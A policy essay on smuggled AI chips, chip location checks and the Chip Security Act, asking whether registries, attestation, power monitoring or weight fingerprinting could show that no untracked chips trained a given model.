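Nvidia has been less enthusiastic about mandatory checks in public than in private, if Representative Bill Foster is right. Foster cosponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of check on exported chips. He recalled that Nvidia's representatives responded to the bill's tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology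 Review. Nvidia has also declined to tell Reuters whether its software could prevent smuggling.

### Objections to location checks

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For 10 million chips, the network would cost at most $1.25 per chip per year, compared with a price of around $30,000 per chip.

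Following up on the alerts could cost much more. If 0.45% of 10 million chips fail every year, 45,000 would stop responding because of ordinary failures, and someone would have to distinguish them from stolen or smuggled ones. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require ten more BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Their listed tasks are writing rules, processing licenses, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. If they also had to investigate every chip that stopped responding, each employee would have 4,500 failed chips a year to check.

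*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It favors a central system of location checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, but warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention.

The most serious of these shortcomings is probably that a chip cannot reply while in transit or switched off. A deadline for installing new chips would help, as would requiring owners to report long shutdowns in advance. BIS could then demand the return of a few chips from any company that claims to have thousands in storage. Diversion between the factory and the data center would still go unnoticed until the deadline passed.

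False delays are easier to deal with. Congestion comes and goes, so a checker can repeat a measurement and use the fastest reply. An operator can slow replies on purpose, but then the chip fails to show that it is near its registered site, which is a warning sign. Unusually fast connections are a problem only if the checker assumes ordinary internet speeds instead of using the speed of light as the limit. An attacker who takes control of a landmark could falsify the measurements, so the landmarks need strong security.

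The chips' private keys need protection too. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts a chip's key could fake its location. They had well-funded governments in mind, but most smugglers in the known cases relied on forged papers and new labels. Ansari argues that the realistic goal is hardware that shows signs of tampering, rather than tamper-proof hardware. Such hardware only helps if inspectors occasionally examine it.

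Software updates can contain vulnerabilities, and an update to add location checks would go to millions of valuable chips. Supporters sometimes dismiss this risk too quickly. For example, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that location checks would add no new hardware vulnerabilities because they would only need a software update.

Privacy is less of a problem if the check is simple. Scher and Thiergart point out that a chip could reveal only its general location, without inspectors entering the building. Nvidia's software collects much more, including how heavily customers use their chips, but a regulator that only wants to know which country a chip is in doesn't need the extra data.

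Nvidia also worries about losing customers' trust. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of its chips, apparently in response to the American tracking proposals, and Nvidia replied that the chips contain no "kill switches" or back doors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that measuring delays requires neither. Some customers may still dislike a foreign government being able to check where their hardware is, and technical arguments won't change that. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. The Megaspeed affair supports this recommendation, because without a third party Nvidia could end up policing its own largest buyers.

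An article in Tech Policy Press objects that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Nvidia's own software has weakened the first objection considerably. The second is correct and is a reason to check users too, but location checks are still useful because most of the smuggling cases involve chips that left their declared location.

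### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. The vote was 42 to 0, according to *Chip Security Act* on wtfvote.us. By July, the bill was set to become part of the Senate's annual defense bill, along with two other chip measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office.

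On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval the measures needed to join the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, but the final text was still unpublished when Scott gave his approval.

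*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the House defense bill in June, is the closest available guide. It would require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips within a year of enactment. The Commerce Department could choose among periodic on-site audits, location checks with landmarks and other methods. It could also accept regular assurances from reliable companies, mainly American ones that keep control of their chips. The amendment would not require kill switches or hardware changes, and Commerce could waive its requirements if they hurt American competitiveness.

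Whether such a law would have caught the known cases depends mostly on which option Commerce picked. Location checks or surprise inspections would have caught most of them. But Super Micro's August 2025 audit was also on-site, and Company-1 allegedly prepared for it with dummies. Rehman criticizes the word "periodic" because inspections that aren't random or at very short notice give operators time to move things.

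The June text also does not require Commerce to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. Janford's chips were officially in Florida, so they might never have been checked. Commerce "may" keep a registry of each chip's location and end user, but is not required to. Without one, inspectors would have no complete list to sample from.

Rehman notes that the current bill gives Commerce twice as long to require the mechanisms as the original bill of May 2025, which allowed 180 days. If the bill passes this month, the requirement may not take effect until December 2027.

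The committee's March version required Commerce to issue a rule that "includes" a duty to inform BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The June version says the rule "may include" one, a small change that could matter more than the delay. If Commerce left the duty out, a company could see thousands of its chips stop responding without having to tell BIS.

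## What do smuggled chips imply for proving that no untracked chips trained a model?

Registries and location checks cover only chips that somebody has listed. A developer trying to reassure a regulator, or a state bound by an AI treaty, might one day have to show that it declared every chip that contributed to a particular training run and that each one passed attestation. Smuggled chips are the best-documented reason to doubt such a claim, because they are working chips that no truthful list includes.

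### What would the developer have to show?

Attestation can support the part of the claim that concerns declared chips. If 10,000 chips sign regular statements about their identity and software for three months, a verifier learns that those chips were present and in an approved state. Showing what they computed is harder, and Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the proposed tools. Even if it worked perfectly, it would show only what those 10,000 chips did. The verifier still couldn't rule out the use of an undeclared chip, because it requests signatures only from chips on its list.

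Scher and Thiergart would establish by elimination that there are no other chips. Inspectors would locate the world's AI chips, set aside facilities too small for a large training run, and check what the remaining ones were doing. A data center passes if it has too few unverified chip-hours for a violation. For example, 10,000 H100s have 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors have confirmed what the chips did in 21 million of those, the remaining 600,000 are enough for about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold for the European Union's strictest rules for AI models. This argument only covers chips that the inspectors have located. Every H100 they don't know about adds 2,160 unverified hours.

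A developer could instead start from the finished model and show that the declared chips did all the computation needed to train it. A complete list of the world's chips would then matter less, but the proof would cover only that model. A state that promised not to train any model above a certain size would still have to account for chips that nobody had connected with a model.

The parties would have to agree on what it means for a chip to have contributed to a model. Chips can contribute by running early experiments or generating training text, possibly years earlier and in another company's data center. Nobody could realistically attest to all of those chips. A workable claim would probably cover only the chips that computed the model's weights, from the first random values to the final version.

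### How much could untracked chips do?

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training run uses perhaps 40% of that. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so 10,000 H100s can perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The table compares this with legal thresholds and past training runs, using figures from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The last column compares the number of chips needed with Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled stock, 660,000 H100e.

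| Threshold or model | Operations | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of the smuggled stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban proposed by Aaron Scher and others in 2025 | 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.05% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,060 | 0.2% |
| EU AI Act: safety evaluations | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,800 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12,200 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 21,200 | 3.2% |
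| California's SB 53: transparency and incident reports | 10²⁶ | 32,200 | 4.9% |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates, since OpenAI has not published its own. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer American models have probably used much more compute. Rahman cites 3.5-fold annual growth in the cost of frontier training runs. If that continued, a flagship run in late 2026 would take at least 3 × 10²⁶ operations, ten times what 10,000 H100s can do in 90 days.

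Chinese developers have trained strong models with less computing power. A forensic report discussed below estimates that DeepSeek used 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months to train V4-Pro, its larger model of April 2026. At 2.3 H100e per chip and the report's assumption of 35% utilization, the training run took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. An untracked stock of 10,000 H100s would be too small to train a frontier American model but more than enough to train a model like V4-Pro.

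These numbers also determine how complete a world registry would have to be. To rule out an undeclared run by counting chips alone, the untracked stock must be smaller than the number of chips the run needs. ChinaTalk's world total was about 20 million H100e, so excluding a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations requires

C > 1 − 32,200 / 20,000,000 ≈ 99.84%

and excluding one of 10²⁵ requires 99.984%. Smuggling to China alone would hold completeness to about 97%. The requirement also gets stricter as the world's stock grows, because the run still needs only 32,200 chips. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A patient developer makes it stricter still: over a year instead of 90 days, a quarter of the chips would do.

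Random inspections could in principle reach this precision. If inspectors made about 1,900 checks and found no false entries, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.16% of entries were false. But if 3% of the world's chips have gone missing, the inspectors would find around 60 false entries, and the proof would fail.

They would also need an equally precise count of the chips in existence, to rule out missing records. Current attempts to account for the world's chips are far less precise. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, find that the supply chain ships significantly more GPUs than data centers outside China report having. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips totaling more than 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly a million H100s, ended up in China. Part of their public evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan by value than Taiwan records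 as exports to China. As with the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records, much of that difference has innocent explanations. Figures like these can reveal only large gaps, so a small number of chips could still be missing from the records.

### Chips in the world and chips in one cluster

The completeness requirement above assumes that one developer gets every untracked chip, but smuggled chips are spread over many buyers. Epoch AI compares the whole smuggled stock to the chips that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025, but xAI could use its chips together. If a thousand Chinese companies each held 660 H100e, none could perform more than about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, well below the European threshold.

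Smuggled chips are probably less evenly spread than that. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases each involve tens of thousands of chips, enough for a large cluster if they went to one buyer. But a cluster of 10,000 H100s needs fast links between the chips and about 12.5 megawatts of power before cooling, and a data center of that size is hard to hide.

With distributed training, the chips might not need to be in one place. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step, over links of 400 gigabits per second or more. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of the changes and average them. An ordinary internet connection can be fast enough for this.

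Rahman simulated a developer trying to avoid notice, with no more than 16 H100e at each site, connections of 100 megabits per second and about two years to finish. Reaching 10²⁴ operations took two sites and $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ took 34 sites and $31 million, and 10²⁶ took 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

The larger results are less alarming than they look. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, so the simulation extrapolates about 200-fold to reach 10²⁶. The small sites also lack the memory for a large model, so the developer has to overtrain a small one. Rahman calculates that the 10²⁶ run would produce a model only as good as one that a normal cluster could train with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about a third of GPT-5's training compute, which is hard to reconcile with Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can match current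 frontier models. The result for 10²⁵ is more worrying, because that run would need 34 small sites, which could fit in ordinary buildings.

Rahman calls a chip registry a "potent countermeasure", especially against distributed training, because scattering the chips wastes much of their capacity. The 10²⁶ FLOP run used about 75,000 H100s. A single cluster using the same 8-bit arithmetic could do as much in two years with about 2,000. A registry that covers most chips therefore makes it much harder to assemble a scattered network.

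Rahman notes that an evader could still use unregistered chips, but that this "would require large-scale smuggling or fabrication". Large-scale smuggling has already happened. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, 75,000 H100s are only about 11% of the computing capacity that smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025. Rahman also warns that many chips already in use cannot be fitted with location checks or similar mechanisms, and that newer methods can combine different types of chips in one training run. A developer could therefore add old, unregistered chips to a declared cluster.

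Proposed rules define clusters by computing speed, so a site with 50 A100s counts as smaller than one with 16 H100s, even though the A100s can have three times as much memory and so can train a larger model. Janford's 400 A100s would have filled eight 50-chip sites. Rahman would also require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP training run by about half.

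### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

The most prominent allegation that a developer trained a model on smuggled chips concerns DeepSeek. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarizes a report based on unnamed sources. The report alleges that Blackwells went into data centers in countries that permitted their sale, passed an inspection by companies that develop server equipment, and were then dismantled and shipped to China for DeepSeek. According to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*, Nvidia replied that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it pursues any tip.

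In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, and that the chips were probably in its data center in Inner Mongolia. *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond, Nvidia declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy criticized American export controls without addressing the allegation. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, not on court records.

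Technical evidence followed in November with Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A developer begins training by filling the model with random numbers, and the order in which a GPU generates them depends partly on how many processor cores it has. Faint traces of these numbers survive in the finished weights, which DeepSeek publishes. The investigators tried about 6 trillion combinations of starting seed and layout to see which reproduced the traces.

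DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched chips with 148 cores (the B200 or B300), and V4-Pro matched chips with 152 (the GB200 or GB300). Chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation), but the best matches for the six models identified as Blackwell-made ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from its model, but any attempt to do so left these signs in place.

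This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, but the fingerprint identifies only the type of chip that generated the starting values. Unemployment Labs infers that chips of the same type trained the model, and says the findings don't establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got them or whether anyone broke the law.

A similar allegation against Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, shows why the location matters. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the American government's claim that Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. Kimi K3 also matches the GB200 or GB300, but it would do so whether Moonshot used smuggled chips in China or rented ones in Malaysia. If Moonshot rented them, every chip could have been at the location listed in a registry.

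A verifier can use the fingerprint to refute some false declarations, but not to confirm a true one. If DeepSeek had declared that it made V4-Pro entirely with Hopper chips, the published weights would contradict it. But if it had declared 2,000 GB200s and used 2,500, the weights would not reveal the difference. Most of the weights in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code are from the Hopper era, but a small part matches the B200 or B300, so different types of chip can leave traces in one model. Developers now know about the method and could evade it by generating the starting values on a permitted chip.

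The case also shows how few chips a serious training run needs. The best estimate for V4-Pro is 2,000 to 2,500 chips, less than 2% of the roughly 140,000 Blackwells that smugglers moved in 2025 by Epoch AI's figures. A world registry would have to be about 99.97% complete to rule out a run of that size by counting chips alone. Even then, it would rule out only the final training run. The official who spoke to Reuters added that DeepSeek had probably used American companies' models to help train its own, a technique called distillation. Those models ran on chips that DeepSeek could not have declared.

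### Do the smuggling cases exaggerate the problem?

A system built for verification would probably lose fewer chips. Smugglers faced no general chip registry, sellers had little duty to look for diversion, and resale in China was legal. Ansari points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check how buyers use the chips after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide a way to do either.

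*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry, a documented chain of custody for each chip, and identity checks on buyers and users, all of which were missing. It compares this system to income tax, where employers withhold money before paying wages and auditors check the returns later. Export controls, by contrast, have mostly relied on self-reporting. The rules are already becoming stricter. Besides the new licenses for Southeast Asia and Brazil, the November rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer isn't subject to the controls, according to Morrison Foerster.

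A developer that wants to prove something about its own model would also have different incentives from a smuggler, who profits when a chip disappears from the records. Every chip the developer can't account for would hurt its case, so an honest developer would help the verifier, which almost nobody in the smuggling cases did.

But a dishonest developer might have more help than the smugglers did, particularly if its government were involved. Company-1 allegedly needed forged leases and replicas to fool Super Micro and a visiting official. A state could give the customs service, the landlord and the power company the same false story, and it could refuse to let inspectors in. Rahman rates both whistleblower programs and a registry with location checks as highly effective against private evaders, but rates the registry as only moderately effective against states and the whistleblower programs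 as weak against them.

Nvidia's sales records also cover only Nvidia's chips. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's domestic AI chips, 904,000 H100e, is larger than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Developers can train large models without Nvidia chips. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", clusters of chips designed specifically for AI, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in the model's weights. A registry would need honest production figures from every manufacturer, including those in the country it was meant to check.

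The chips already lost are a more immediate problem. Even if a registry opened tomorrow and recorded every new chip, it would still be missing the smuggled ones. At Epoch AI's median estimate, these could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, or 20 times California's threshold. They could still support a training run of that size as the world's computing capacity grew and their share of it shrank. At the replacement rate from the American supercomputing center, about 98% would still be working after five years.

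China could offer owners of smuggled chips an amnesty in exchange for registration. Legal resale might make that easier, because owners would have less to fear from the Chinese government than from the US government. But Ferreira reports that Moonshot's purchases also circumvented Chinese import controls, so some owners might still not come forward.

On balance, the smuggling cases are a poor guide to how many new chips a good registry would lose track of, though they give a much better idea of how many existing chips it would lack on its first day. They probably exaggerate the problem that untracked chips pose for an American developer. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so one government could register most of it and question the people who run it. China received about 10%, much of it through channels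 that nobody recorded properly. If the Chinese government promised that no undeclared training run had taken place, anyone checking would start with a much worse list of chips, and that government would also control access to the evidence.

### Could evidence about one run or site compensate?

To check a claim about one model, a verifier could focus on the site where the developer says it trained the model. Power use gives a useful upper limit on the number of chips there. If 10,000 H100s should draw 12.5 megawatts and the meters agree to within 2%, the site could have at most about 200 more. Power use is weaker evidence of what the chips are doing. Ansari notes that power readings can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations or other heavy computing, and that no published study measures how often they would raise a false alarm.

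The verifier would also have to make sure that chips elsewhere weren't contributing to the training over the network. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the bandwidth in and out of a group of chips so that they can send answers to users but not exchange training updates. The same kind of limit could isolate a declared cluster, but it would have to be tight. In Rahman's simulation, an illicit run of 10²⁵ operations costs $31 million at 100 megabits per second but $2.8 billion at 10. Monitoring ordinary internet traffic for signs of training is much less promising, because each site needs less than 40 megabits per second and its operator can disguise the traffic pattern.

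People can also carry data in by hand. In the account cited by Fortune, engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives, but a drive could as easily hold a partly trained model. A verifier would therefore need to know what entered the building as well as what passed through the cables.

Re-running parts of the training would address this more directly. The developer would save the model at regular intervals, and the verifier would pick a few intervals at random, repeat the calculations and compare the results. If they matched all the way from the starting values to the final model, the developer could not have brought in a model partly trained elsewhere. The declared chips must also have had enough free hours to do the work, or the developer could have used other chips and attributed the results to the declared ones. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running the calculations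 in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order" between rival states. A domestic regulator might find it easier.

Outsiders can do a rougher version with public information. Unemployment Labs estimated the operations needed to train each model by multiplying its active parameters by its training data, then divided by the speed of the chips. This gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek had disclosed 2,048. But the full range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000 chips. A range that wide is precise enough to expose a developer that declares only a tenth of its chips, but not one that leaves out a fifth.

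Employees may be the best source of information about an undeclared training run. A network of hundreds of small sites needs people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman would extend whistleblower rewards from chip diversion to unauthorized training, modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. This would need no new hardware and would work for chips that are already missing, but it would offer little protection to an engineer working on a state project in Inner Mongolia.

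Inspectors who visited that data center could count the Blackwells, read their serial numbers and ask Nvidia who bought them. Countries have allowed short-notice inspections of much more sensitive places. According to Rahman, the United States and Russia made 18 a year at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. But China has not agreed to such inspections for AI, and inspectors can only ask to visit a site they have some reason to suspect.

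This evidence can compensate better for an incomplete world list of chips when the training run is larger. To perform 10²⁶ operations, a developer needs about 40 megawatts in one place for 90 days or, in Rahman's simulation, thousands of small sites for up to two years. Either would give satellite analysts, power companies, banks and employees a fair chance of noticing something. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about four megawatts in one place, or 34 sites that each draw about 20 kilowatts. Even good intelligence could miss that, so a state would still need an almost complete list of chips to prove it had done no such run.
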